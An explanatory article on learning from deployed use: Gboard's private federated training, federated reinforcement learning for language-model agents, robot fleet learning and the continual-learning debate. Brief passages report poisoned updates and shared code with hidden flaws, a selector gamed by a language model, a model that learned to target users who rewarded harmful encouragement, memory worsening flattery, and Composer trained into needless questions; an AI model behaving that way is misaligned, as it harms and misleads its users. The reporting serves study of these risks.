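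Under a *privacy budget* of $\varepsilon$, adding or removing one phone can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. Xu, in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, calls a budget of 10 reasonable and 1 strong. The 2023 Gboard models that rank candidate words while someone types had budgets between 5.1 and 9.6. A budget of 9 allows a factor of about 8,000, which is a weak guarantee, but this is a worst-case limit and the actual leakage may be much smaller.

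For the models that predict the next word, Xu and colleagues report budgets on a different scale, called zCDP, on which lower numbers also mean stronger privacy. These are four of their live tests:

| Language | Estimated phones | Budget (zCDP) | Model it replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany) | 3.2 million | 0.48 | word-sequence counts | +12.5% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 1.86 | word-sequence counts | +7.8% |
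| English (US) | 13 million | 1.31 | neural network without added noise | +0.1% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 0.45 | neural network without added noise | +0.3% |

The large gains came where a neural network replaced a model based on counts of short word sequences, so they reflect the better model as well as any benefit of pooling. The other two rows suggest that the noise reduced accuracy only slightly. Small language groups did get somewhat weaker privacy. Training for Portugal took only 530 rounds, but one phone could take part in up to eight of them, while training for Brazil took 3,600 rounds and no phone took part in more than three.

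### How Gboard trains now

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that learned from user data used federated learning with differential privacy. These small models first train on artificial phone conversations written by a large language model, which gave 22.8% higher next-word accuracy, in relative terms, than ordinary web text. Xu and Zhang still call the later federated training on users' typing critical for launching a model.

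The older system had trouble reaching its users. Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* explains that a phone takes part only while it is charging, connected to Wi-Fi and not in use. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model that trained for 38 days. Of the about 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished it. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, so their owners' typing had more influence on the model.

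Google's new system moves the training from phones to its servers. Phones now encrypt their raw training data and upload it. The servers decrypt the data only inside *trusted execution environments*, which are sealed areas of a computer that even its operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Each upload carries a list of the programs that may use it. A separate sealed system gives the decryption keys only to those programs, and the keys expire, for example after 30 days. Google publishes the programs in a public log, so outsiders can check what they do. Google still calls this federated learning, because in 2024 its researchers redefined the term around users' control of their data instead of where the computation happens. The protection depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions of it have known security limitations.

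With the new system, the Japanese model made even use of 17.8 million uploads, which arrived in about six days. Even participation also improves privacy. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone's data appeared more than three times, compared with a maximum of eight in the old system, so the model needed little more than half as much noise for the same privacy budget.

Google then compared English models in an A/B test with 3.5 million phones per version. The best new model had a third of the old one's privacy budget, which means stronger privacy, and took three weeks to train instead of two months. Typing speed and the share of words people changed stayed about the same. The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the chat models that researchers have trained on users' follow-up messages.

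### A free label for every word

Gboard avoids most of the difficulties that other deployed systems face, because the next word a person types is an immediate label that nobody has to annotate. If the keyboard suggests "dinner" and the person types "lunch", the phone has the right answer within a second. It gets that answer whatever the keyboard suggested, so the bandit problem is mostly absent, although a suggestion may sometimes influence what people write. Nobody has to work out which of many earlier actions caused the result, either. McMahan and colleagues write that an ideal problem for federated learning has, among other properties, labels that arise naturally from use. Gboard shows that millions of devices can improve a shared model when feedback is immediate and clear, but it provides no evidence about pooling late or ambiguous outcomes.

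The keyboard also learns slowly, even though its feedback arrives quickly. Training takes three weeks, about a hundred times as long as Cursor's five-hour cycle. Slow training would matter less for a system like Spotify's, whose outcomes take two months to arrive.

### Agents that pool rewards

*Federated reinforcement learning* learns from rewards instead of typed words. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a typical round. The server sends the current policy to the agents, each agent acts in its own environment and computes an update from its rewards, and the server combines the updates.

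*FedMOA* (2026) describes earlier work in this area as largely limited to small or linear models and older methods. *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an algorithm whose average regret per episode shrinks towards zero, while communication grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Going from a thousand episodes to a million would roughly double the communication. But the guarantee requires a linear model, so it does not cover language models.

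Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fed-SE*, tested language-model agents with rare rewards. Five clients each had a different simulated environment, such as an online shop or a maze, and got a single verdict of success or failure per attempt. In each of 20 rounds, the clients tried their tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, kept the successful attempts, and trained a small adapter to imitate these and earlier successes. The server averaged the adapters and sent the result back. Chen and colleagues compared this with three ways of training on fixed example runs:

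| Success rate | Each client alone, fixed examples | Federated averaging, fixed examples | One central model, everyone's fixed examples | Fed-SE, learning from new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in several steps) | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
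| Maze | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Wordle (guessing a word) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Reported average | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Fed-SE's lead combines the benefit of pooling with that of learning from new attempts. Chen and colleagues didn't test clients that learned from their own new successes without sharing them, so it's unclear how much of the maze result came from the other four environments. Comparing federated averaging with clients trained alone isolates the effect of pooling better. In that comparison, pooling added only three points on average and lowered results by seven points in the online shop. Training one central model on everyone's examples did worse on average than training each client alone, which Chen and colleagues attribute to conflicts between the tasks. The rewards were rare but not delayed, since each attempt was judged as soon as it ended.

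*Federated preference learning* pools people's choices between answers. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each user picks the better of two replies, and the user's device trains a small model, called a selector, to predict such choices. The server averages the selectors, uses the result to label new pairs of replies, and trains a language model on those labels. Because a language model can learn to produce replies that a single selector will choose without getting better, a second version groups users with similar tastes, trains a selector for each group, and combines the selectors' choices by vote. A reply wrongly chosen by one group's selector then still needs votes from others.

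Wu and colleagues found that both versions improved on the original language models, but they tested on a benchmark they had built, not on users' phones. The feedback was also an opinion given at the time, so the method has the same weaknesses as thumbs-up votes. No company seems to have reported federated reinforcement learning or preference learning for a language model at anything like Gboard's scale.

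### Uneven clients and poisoned updates

Federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more data, which can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, a client whose attempts all succeed or all fail contributes nothing, however many it makes. *Fed-GRPO* (2026) reports that the spread of rewards varied substantially between clients in the same round, and argues that clients with a stronger learning signal should get more weight. Local training also left more than 96.2% of the model's parameters unchanged, so a client could send much less data by sending only the changes. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that could still mean up to 266 million changed parameters.

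If the server waits for every client, it can update the shared model only as fast as the slowest one responds, as *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) points out. Updating without the slow clients loses their experience, so a business whose cases take three months to resolve would have less influence on the shared model than one whose cases take a day.

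Some participants may send harmful updates on purpose. Without clipping, one phone could send an update large enough to outweigh thousands of honest ones. With Gboard's settings, 65 malicious phones in a round of 6,500 can shift the average by at most 1% of the limit $C$. Small shifts in the same direction could still add up over many rounds, which is another reason to restrict how often a phone takes part. Secure aggregation makes harmful updates harder to detect because the server can't inspect them individually. The server can also combine updates by a rule that is less sensitive to extremes, such as taking the median, but this may also discard unusual updates from speakers of a rare dialect.

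An attacker can also corrupt the experience itself. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies training in which computers share the text of their attempts instead of weight updates. An attacker could share a program that passes every test but contains a hidden flaw, and the other computers would learn to imitate it. To defend against this, the paper proposes checking how probable the shared text is under the model and having another language model filter it. Fed-SE gives an idea of the possible damage, although it involved no attacker. Its success rate fell from 66.1% to 40.5% when Chen and colleagues stopped filtering out failed attempts. A client that reported its failures as successes would get past that filter.

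### Personal layers over a shared model

Honest clients may still want different things. One law firm may want short answers while another wants every exception spelled out. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) argues that a single language model can't satisfy all clients in such cases, and proposes reward models adapted to each client's preferences.

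A common design shares most of the network and keeps a few layers or an adapter private to each client. The shared part learns what the clients have in common, and the private part learns how each one differs. Donahue and Kleinberg calculate the benefit of a similar approach, in which each client mixes its own average with the pooled one. In their example, three clients have 30 data points each and a fourth has 300. The best mixture reduces the small clients' expected error by 16% and the large client's by 2%. If each client can also choose how much weight to give every other client, the small clients' error falls by 19%. These figures are for simple averages, so the gains for a neural network could be quite different.

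### Permission to learn from customers

Wu and colleagues argue that training on private data without explicit consent may break European and Californian privacy law. Keeping the raw data on the phone reduces the risk of exposure, but the model still learns from the data. Google turns federated learning on by default in Gboard and lets users turn it off. But users have to opt in to donate speech recordings, and Google keeps these snippets for up to 18 months.

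AI providers usually have different training policies for consumer and business data. By late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' chats unless the user opted out, but by default they didn't train on business customers' data. These terms can change, and individual contracts can differ. Businesses hold many of the most useful delayed outcomes, such as repeat purchases, refunds and reverted code, so a provider that may train only on consumer chats sees mostly what people thought of an answer at the time. Those chats may also be a biased sample, for example if people who discuss sensitive matters are more likely to opt out.

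Some businesses might agree to share data through the sealed servers in Google's new system, because they could check which programs will use the data before uploading it. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a related project that privately summarizes how people use AI features on their phones. These summaries can help developers find common failures.

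But a business needs a privacy guarantee that covers the whole company, and Gboard's covers only one phone. If 5,000 employees type the name of a secret product, hiding any one employee's contribution doesn't hide the name. The server would have to treat each company as a single participant. If 100 companies took part and the server added the same noise, the noise in the average would be 7% of $C$ for each weight, 65 times Gboard's level of about 0.1%. A provider would need 6,500 companies in every round to match Gboard.

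## Robot fleets that share trial and error

*Fleet learning* means training one policy on the pooled experience of many machines that do similar work. A company that owns its robots can pool their raw recordings and has less need of the privacy techniques used in Gboard. Collecting that experience is hard. A coding agent can make a thousand attempts at once on copied files, but a robot takes two or three minutes to pack a phone into its box, and buying more computers doesn't make it faster. Somebody then has to unpack the box, put every part back in place and record whether the attempt succeeded. A bad attempt may also damage the phone or the robot.

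Robots are a severe test of learning from sparse feedback, because a single yes-or-no judgment is the only feedback on thousands of movements. Delay is a smaller problem, because that judgment comes within minutes of the first movement.

### Two years of sorting waste

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google project in which 23 robots learned to sort recyclables and rubbish in three working office buildings. Training began in simulation, where robots can make many attempts without breaking anything, and continued on experience from the offices. The policy also received information from existing computer-vision systems to help it with objects it had never handled.

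Over 24 months, the training data grew to 9,527 hours, or only about four hours per robot per week. Measuring the results was also slow. The team ran 4,800 trials across 240 arrangements of waste bins to compare designs, test the effect of more data and try new objects.

### Credit for each part of an attempt

Later projects start from a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the cloth" and outputs the robot's next short movement. These models learn largely by imitating people who steer robots by remote control. A model that only imitates can't be expected to outperform the people it copies, and its small errors add up over a long task. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, therefore adds trial and error with a method called RECAP.

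RECAP learns from human demonstrations, from the robot's own attempts, and from corrections, in which a person takes over partway through an attempt. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value model $V$, learns from all this data to predict how many steps the robot still needs to finish, expressed as a negative number. The credit for the actions from step $t$ to step $t+N$ is

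$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes and $r_k$ charges for the time each step takes. Suppose a robot folding a shirt is expected to need another 60 seconds. If it works for 10 seconds and then needs only 45 more, the credit is −10 − 45 + 60 = +5. If it crumples a sleeve and then needs 65 more, the credit is −15. The method resembles the value estimates for coding agents, with a charge for time added.

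RECAP labels each recorded action "good" if its credit was high enough and "bad" otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, with the label rather than the credit itself as an extra input. During deployment, this input is always set to "good". Suppose that, with the shirt in a certain position, 60% of the recorded pulls are quick and 40% are slow, and that 20% of the quick pulls and 80% of the slow ones were labeled good. Slow pulls then make up 0.32/0.44, or 73%, of the good actions, so the policy will pull slowly 73% of the time instead of 40%.

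This lets RECAP reuse data from older policies and learn from failures, which ordinary imitation has to discard. It also avoids policy gradients, which are difficult to use with these models because the probability of a given movement is hard to calculate. But the policy can only learn to favor movements similar to those in its data. If the data contains no example of smoothing the sleeve first, the label won't lead the robot to try it.

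On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. If throughput means tasks completed per hour, fewer failures could explain the whole gain only if the robot had previously failed at least two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, it must also have become faster. A trained robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

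### From one robot's mistake to every robot's policy

In each round of RECAP, the robots collect data and then the engineers train a new policy. In 2026, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot published systems that keep training a shared policy while the robots work. *SOP* describes the basic arrangement. Each robot uploads its attempt when it finishes, a central computer updates the policy, and the robots load the new version between attempts. A new version typically reaches them in seconds to tens of seconds. In tests with one, two and four robots, the time needed to reach a given level of performance fell almost in proportion to the size of the fleet.

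*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to train one policy on 16 two-armed robots. Four robots restocked groceries, and the rest made tea, juice or cocktails or packed shoes, in attempts that typically lasted three to five minutes. Data from an attempt took a median of 41 seconds to reach the training computer, and a new policy took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. Together, the two transfers typically took less time than one attempt at making tea. Cursor's cycle takes five hours, but the robots' transfer times exclude training.

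The reward is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. A critic learns the value of each second of movement from the target

$$y=r+\gamma^{30}\,\text{Quantile}_\tau\big(V(s')\big)$$

Here $r$ is any reward earned in that second, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and 30 is the number of commands the robot carries out per second. The value of success therefore passes backwards through the attempt one second at a time. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9999 per command, so a reward four minutes away keeps nearly half its value.

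The value model $V$ gives a range of values for each situation, based on the actions in the recordings. Suppose half of the recorded actions had a value of 0.2 and half 0.8. The average is 0.5, but the 60th percentile is 0.8. Using a percentile above the median assumes that the policy can learn to pick the better recorded actions, and it avoids guessing about actions that nobody has tried. The system uses a lower percentile when the value model is less certain.

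A four-minute attempt makes a chain of 240 such estimates, so the value of a success can take a long time to reach the early movements. Wang and colleagues therefore passed values back ten seconds at a time on the long tasks during the first stage of training, which used 652 hours of older recordings. This cut the chain to 24 estimates. They returned to one-second steps during live training. Longer steps worked less well at that stage, and the researchers suspect this was because those steps mixed the robot's actions with those of people who had taken over.

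Live training lasted four hours and added about 60 robot-hours of experience. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1:

| | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Imitation plus human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| New method, older recordings only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| New method with live training | 0.99 | 0.91 |

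Most of the benefit came on the long tasks, which left more room for improvement than the grocery tasks. The last two rows differ in the amount of data as well as its freshness, so live updating may not account for the whole gain. However, RECAP received two rounds of about 60 robot-hours and still scored lower. AgiBot's team built that version of RECAP itself, and Physical Intelligence might have got better results with the method.

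Human judges scored each step of the long tasks, giving half marks for small flaws or a second try, so a score of 0.91 also doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeeded. If a task has six steps and each one independently succeeds 91% of the time, only 57% of attempts get every step right.

### Where scarce human help should go

People could still take over during this live training when a robot got into trouble. Training on such corrections is standard, but it takes a lot of labour. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the successful attempts kept from this stage, people were in control from 40% of the time for a phone-charging task to 75% for flower arranging. For packing phones it was 58%, so a fleet of 96 robots would have needed about 56 people steering at any moment.

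Robots need less human help as their policy improves. In a later collection of phone-packing attempts, people were in control only 4.5% of the time. At that rate, 96 robots would occupy about four operators. A real fleet would probably need more, because several robots can get into trouble at once and somebody has to notice when they do.

*Fleet-DAgger* (2022), from a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, addresses how to supervise many robots with limited human attention. An earlier method for a single robot, ThriftyDAgger, uses a fixed budget of interventions for situations that are unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. With a fleet, the robot in the most trouble may not be the best one to help. Suppose one operator is free while two robots struggle. The first has a 90% chance of failing because a balloon has drifted onto its table. The second has a 60% chance of failing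 to insert a plug, a task that every robot repeats all day. Helping the first robot is more likely to save the current attempt, but correcting the second could improve thousands of later attempts.

The AgiBot experiments used a simpler rule, in which operators watched the robots and took over when they thought it necessary. Under this rule, adding robots soon stopped helping. On phone packing, training on corrections from 8 robots instead of 4 raised the success rate from 32.5% to 65.0%, but using 16 raised it only to 67.5%. On stool assembly, going from 8 robots to 16 lowered success from 80.0% to 63.3%. Yu and colleagues suggest that operators' limited capacity to watch and intervene may be one reason, though the data also changed in other ways.

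### Learning from the fleet's own successes

Yu and colleagues therefore used corrections only to prepare the policy. After that, people marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, but gave no further demonstrations or corrections. The policy learned by imitating the fleet's successful attempts. Under idealised conditions, this is a form of reinforcement learning. If $J$ is the policy's success rate and $T$ is the number of short bursts of movement in an attempt, the average update is

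$$\frac{\nabla_\theta J}{T\,J}$$

so it points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The proof assumes that all the successes come from the current policy, whereas the fleet's store also contains older ones.

The failures determined which parts of successful attempts the policy practised most. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched the successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches, comparing camera images and joint positions. Training used those stretches, plus a second on either side, more often. If a robot dropped the lid of the phone box, for example, the policy would practise placing the lid, using successful examples from any robot in the fleet.

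With this selection and 16 robots, the success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the policy instead practised all successes equally, the rate fell to 64.2%. Even with the selection, it fell to 57.5% if training left out the extra seconds on either side.

The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had taken no part in collecting the data:

| Task | Success after human corrections | Success after fleet learning | Robots in training | People steering the robots |
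|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 75.0% |

The gains on the middle tasks are too large to be chance. The last column is a weaker standard than it looks, because the human operators had to work through a robot's arms, which is awkward. The six operators' success rates at packing phones ranged from 25% to 95%, and an attempt counted as a failure if the operator made no progress for more than eight seconds.

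Human instruction also raised success rates more than the fleet's own experience did. Average success across the five tasks was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after corrections and 97.3% after fleet learning. The success rate for packing a phone started at 1.7%. At that rate, a fleet making a thousand attempts would have only 17 successes to imitate, so it could hardly have started learning without the corrections.

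### A day with 96 robots

The largest training run produced 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours, excluding an hour's break for lunch, or about 24 attempts a minute. Each attempt needed a verdict and a reset. On average, 65 of the 96 robots were moving. About one of the 31 idle robots was stopped by a fault, so most of the others were presumably waiting between attempts. Doubling the fleet would double the number of resets and verdicts needed, but it would not require more people to steer the robots.

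A failure, such as a lost network connection or a faulty joint, occurred every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted the affected robot's software while the others carried on, so the robots lost only 1.3% of their time to failures. Yu and colleagues also replayed the day's records under a stricter schedule, in which every update waits for all the robots to finish an attempt. Under that schedule, the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts, mainly because some robots' attempts or pauses were much longer than others'.

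When robots work at their own pace, some attempts come from slightly older policies. This seems to do little harm if the policies are recent. In the 16-robot test, the fleet had its highest success rate, 86.7%, when it received a new policy every 500 training steps. The rate was 80.0% with updates every 1,500 steps and 75.0% with updates every 100 steps. The most frequent updates may have produced the lowest rate because the robots gathered too little experience with each version.

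### What more robots add

Yu and colleagues trained policies for packing phones with six sizes of fleet, all starting from the policy that failed 25 times in 120:

| Robots | Failures in 120 tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 35 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 9 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 6 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 2 | 98.3% |

The gains shrink quickly in percentage points, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. On phone packing, the number of failures roughly halved with each doubling from 4 robots to 32. The evidence beyond 32 robots is weaker, because the results for 32 and 96 robots differ by only seven failures, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. On assembling a stool, going from 16 robots to 32 added one success in 120 tests, and on arranging flowers, 16 robots did no better than 8. Returns had flattened on some tasks, but phone packing could probably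 still improve with more robots.

The smallest fleets made the policy worse. With four robots, the success rate at packing phones fell from 79.2% to 50.8%. Yu and colleagues think a small fleet may record too few kinds of success to match the failures it encounters. The rule for pooling feedback is that sharing helps most when each site has little data and the sites are alike. Identical robots doing the same task fit that description well.

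The experiment can't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more experience. Each robot trained for the same length of time, so 96 robots collected about six times as much data as 16. Sixteen robots might do as well if they trained for six days. A company with 96 robots already at work would still reach the same performance sooner, and would see more variation between machines.

Driving fleets pool experience on a larger scale because their most important situations are rare. Suppose serious crashes happen once per million kilometres and a new version reduces them by 20%. The standard sample-size formula requires about 400 million kilometres per version to detect that difference. Ten thousand cars, each driving 100 kilometres a day, would take 400 days to cover that distance with one version. Companies therefore record unusual events short of a crash, such as sudden braking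 or a driver taking over, and use the recordings to retrain and test later versions, so the learning happens between releases. No driving company seems to have published evidence that it updates a policy in use with rewards from events on the road.

### New machines and new places

Even robots of the same model differ in calibration and wear. During the 96-robot run, Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while Robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. On the phone-charging task, training on corrections from one robot reduced success on the two test robots from 15.8% to 0.8%, possibly because the policy had adapted to one machine and one operator's habits.

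But experience from one robot can carry over to others if training changes less of the model. Yu and colleagues also tested a method that freezes the main model and learns only small adjustments to the robot's movements. After about 70 attempts on one robot, with a person in control about 40% of the time, the test robots' success rate at charging phones rose from 60.0% to 75.8%. The same method slightly lowered scores on the flower and stool tasks, so the benefit isn't reliable.

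Whether a fleet's experience transfers to other places is less clear. All 96 robots worked at one site and trained on one task at a time. Wang and colleagues' policy handled eight tasks and various shop layouts, but again on a single type of robot. Physical Intelligence's laundry robot worked in a new home, but its initial training included tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot.

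Different robots also need a common way to describe movement, since the same command may turn one robot's hand upwards and another's sideways. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives the hands of all its robots the same orientation in the data, though the robots still differ in how many joints they have. Its later training stage uses about 10,000 hours of recorded movements and shows how one model can learn from recordings of different robots. Pooling the robots' trial and error is harder, because a movement that fails with a weak gripper may work with a strong one. Yu and colleagues leave mixed fleets to future work.

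## The dispute over whether deployment can become the main source of learning

Researchers disagree about whether agents working for lawyers or wholesalers could ever learn more from deployment than from practice before release. These agents can't retry a task as the phone-packing robots could, within minutes, after people reset the table. Dwarkesh Patel thinks such agents will have to learn mainly from deployment. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the methods will work on slow tasks and fears the results if they do work. A group of reinforcement learning researchers argues that deployed agents should never stop learning, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks models may not need to keep learning after release.

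### Progress where practice is cheap

In a 2026 essay, Patel says he thinks models have learned to use computers much more slowly than to write code, although the results of computer tasks are often easy to check. He attributes the gap to grindability, or how easily a task can be repeated. If he is right, models will struggle to learn how to win court cases or elections, even though anyone can check who won.

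Computer use is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Patel himself mentions two other causes of slow progress: models see too little good image and video data early in training, and an hour of video takes up about as much context as a million tokens of text. Progress may not even have been slow. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

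Developers can also make a task repeatable by copying the websites it involves. Patel expects coding agents to take over this work, which is laborious now, and computer use to improve quickly once they do. How widely the method can be applied depends on what the copy has to reproduce. A checkout page has a limited set of responses to clicks, whereas a simulated election would have to reproduce the voters. The simulated wholesale business was an intermediate case, in which restaurants reacted to short deliveries according to rules its makers had written.

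Patel says the laboratories are betting that practice on enough repeatable tasks will produce a general skill that carries over to other tasks. He calls this an open question but doubts the skill will carry over that far. As evidence, he cites Amodei's remark that models can get worse when they work with longer contexts than they saw in training. Patel takes this as a hint that short tasks don't prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was explaining a technical fault that he thinks training on longer contexts can fix.

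### How much data a weight update needs

Patel considers deployment data the most valuable kind, because it shows what people actually use a model for and where it fails. Learning from it is difficult because a model learns quickly from text in its context but slowly through changes to its weights. He illustrates the difference with Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token it reads. Its weights can store only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, roughly 35 million times less.

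Such a detailed memory soon becomes too large. If a new employee takes in the equivalent of a million tokens a week, the working memory for six months, or 26 million tokens, would fill about 8.3 terabytes. That is some 60 times the size of the model, and every user would need a separate memory. Newer designs compress this memory, so the real figure could be far lower. But Patel also thinks people get better at a job by turning experience into intuitions, which keeping a complete record doesn't do.

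He therefore wants the lessons stored in the weights, and points out that successful online learning products, such as Cursor's Tab, have each had to learn the same thing from a great many users. The *CLaaS* experiment suggests that weight updates can sometimes work with less feedback, since its agent improved a great deal over only 100 situations. But all 100 involved the same kind of attack, which is much easier to learn than how one company's departments work together.

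Patel suggests two ways for a model to learn more from scarce experience. One is on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model to act without its notes as it would with them. In the other, which he calls dreaming, the model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. He compares dreaming to EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. Patel calls dreaming much more speculative than self-distillation, since a workplace is harder to simulate than a game. A wholesaler's agent would also have to guess at the sales its records leave out.

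### A week of work and one thumb

Patel forecasts that by the end of 2027, an AI may be able to work alongside someone for a full week, after which the person gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the shared model would absorb what the AI learned that week. He expects models to improve mainly through use by then, with each user benefiting from everyone else's sessions.

One vote a week is very sparse feedback, but in this scheme the vote only decides whether to keep the lessons drawn from that week's work. The model would therefore need far fewer votes than if they were its only training signal. The vote is still a crude filter, since it keeps or discards all of a week's lessons together, even if 18 are sound and 2 are wrong.

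Users also vote before many outcomes are known. The developer who asked for recurring invoices would have given a thumbs-up in autumn, and the model would have gone on mishandling local time for other customers all winter. Unless companies agree to share their data, the shared model would also miss much of the experience that Patel values most, because the large providers don't train on business customers' data by default.

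### Rewards after hours or days

Lambert explained his doubts in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* in June 2025. At the time, models in training wrote 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, while the tasks people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million. If every token contributed equally to the result, going from 100,000 tokens to 100 million would require a thousand times as many attempts to isolate one token's effect. Lambert also noted that models can usually attempt the hardest tasks least often.

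Lambert doubted that existing products had overcome this. OpenAI had said that it trained Deep Research, which writes long research reports, on tasks using a browser and other tools. Lambert inferred that training had improved the model at the separate parts of the work, and that prompting then joined them together. His inference is plausible, but he based it on a few sentences from OpenAI. He also gave a good argument against his own pessimism. Researchers had once expected that models would need a reward for each step to learn difficult mathematics, but simpler methods worked better.

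Later work has weakened one of Lambert's arguments. He had compared slow tasks to complex robotics, where training the whole system by reinforcement learning was not the leading method. Since then, robot fleets have improved by learning from a single verdict on thousands of movements. But they began with human demonstrations and corrections, which is similar to Lambert's advice to choose a model's first example runs carefully. The fleets also trained successfully on attempts by slightly older policies, which he had listed as another obstacle.

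None of this involved waiting days for a reward. The closest test is the wholesale simulation, where one profit figure covered up to 30 mornings of decisions. The gain could have been due to chance, and the trainer had to restore the same morning four times to get it. Lambert's doubt about slow outcomes therefore remains unresolved.

Lambert's other objection is that success could be harmful. Social media feeds already learn continuously from their users, and he points out that TikTok can work out someone's interests within minutes. A chatbot learns from private conversations, which are far more intimate, and he called such technology something "I don't even want to try". The simulation by Williams and colleagues supports his concern, because their model learned to identify the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Composer's unnecessary questions show that a company can also accidentally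 train a system to frustrate its users.

Lambert would prefer models with fixed weights that remember past chats, or models on people's own devices that learn only from their owners. The first option reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI found cases in which memory made flattery worse. A private model would learn without the company's involvement, but its owner could still train it to flatter.

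### Agents that never stop learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed agent should go on learning for as long as it receives a reward it can trust. They describe learning as a rule

$$\sigma:\mathcal H\to\Delta(\Pi)$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of possible histories, where a history records everything the agent has done and observed. $\Pi$ is the set of policies the agent could adopt, and $\Delta(\Pi)$ means that the rule gives each policy a probability. An agent has stopped learning when it settles on one policy whatever happens next. A problem calls for *continual* reinforcement learning if the best agents never settle on one policy. This description doesn't allow resets, because an agent can only add to its history.

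Behdin and colleagues think that, unlike a program that plays checkers perfectly, most deployed agents need to keep learning because the world is too complicated for any policy available to them to be best everywhere. The world also keeps changing, partly because of what the agents do.

A simple example shows how an agent's estimates can become outdated if it stops learning. Suppose 70% of an assistant's first 1,000 user ratings are positive, and then a change in the product cuts the rate to 50%. After another 100 ratings, an average of all of them would still be about 68%. An estimate that moves 5% of the way towards each new rating would, on average, be almost exactly right. However, its typical error before the change would have been about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the full average. At one rating a day, the 100 ratings would also take more than three months to arrive.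 An agent that never stops learning can adapt, but when feedback is sparse, it must either adapt slowly or react to noise.

Both commercial successes in the paper, Cursor's Tab and Lyft's ride matching, have plenty of fast feedback. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began using online reinforcement learning to match riders with drivers. Each match determines where a driver will be next, so it affects later matches. Lyft tested the method with *switchback experiments*, which alternate between two policies over time. According to Behdin and colleagues, drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year. At 300 million, the gain would be about ten cents per match, which only a company with a huge number of rides could detect.

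Behdin and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't cover every deployment. A robot vacuum cleaner gets detailed feedback in an instrumented factory but very little in somebody's home. If a reward comes too late to show which action earned it, an agent may still learn from changes in the estimated value of its situation, as a coding agent does with a critic. Without any reward, it has nothing to learn from. They object that many companies get reliable feedback from clicks, sales or acceptance rates and still use fixed policies. That criticism is fair, but it hardly applies to a lawyer's agent that waits a year for a verdict.

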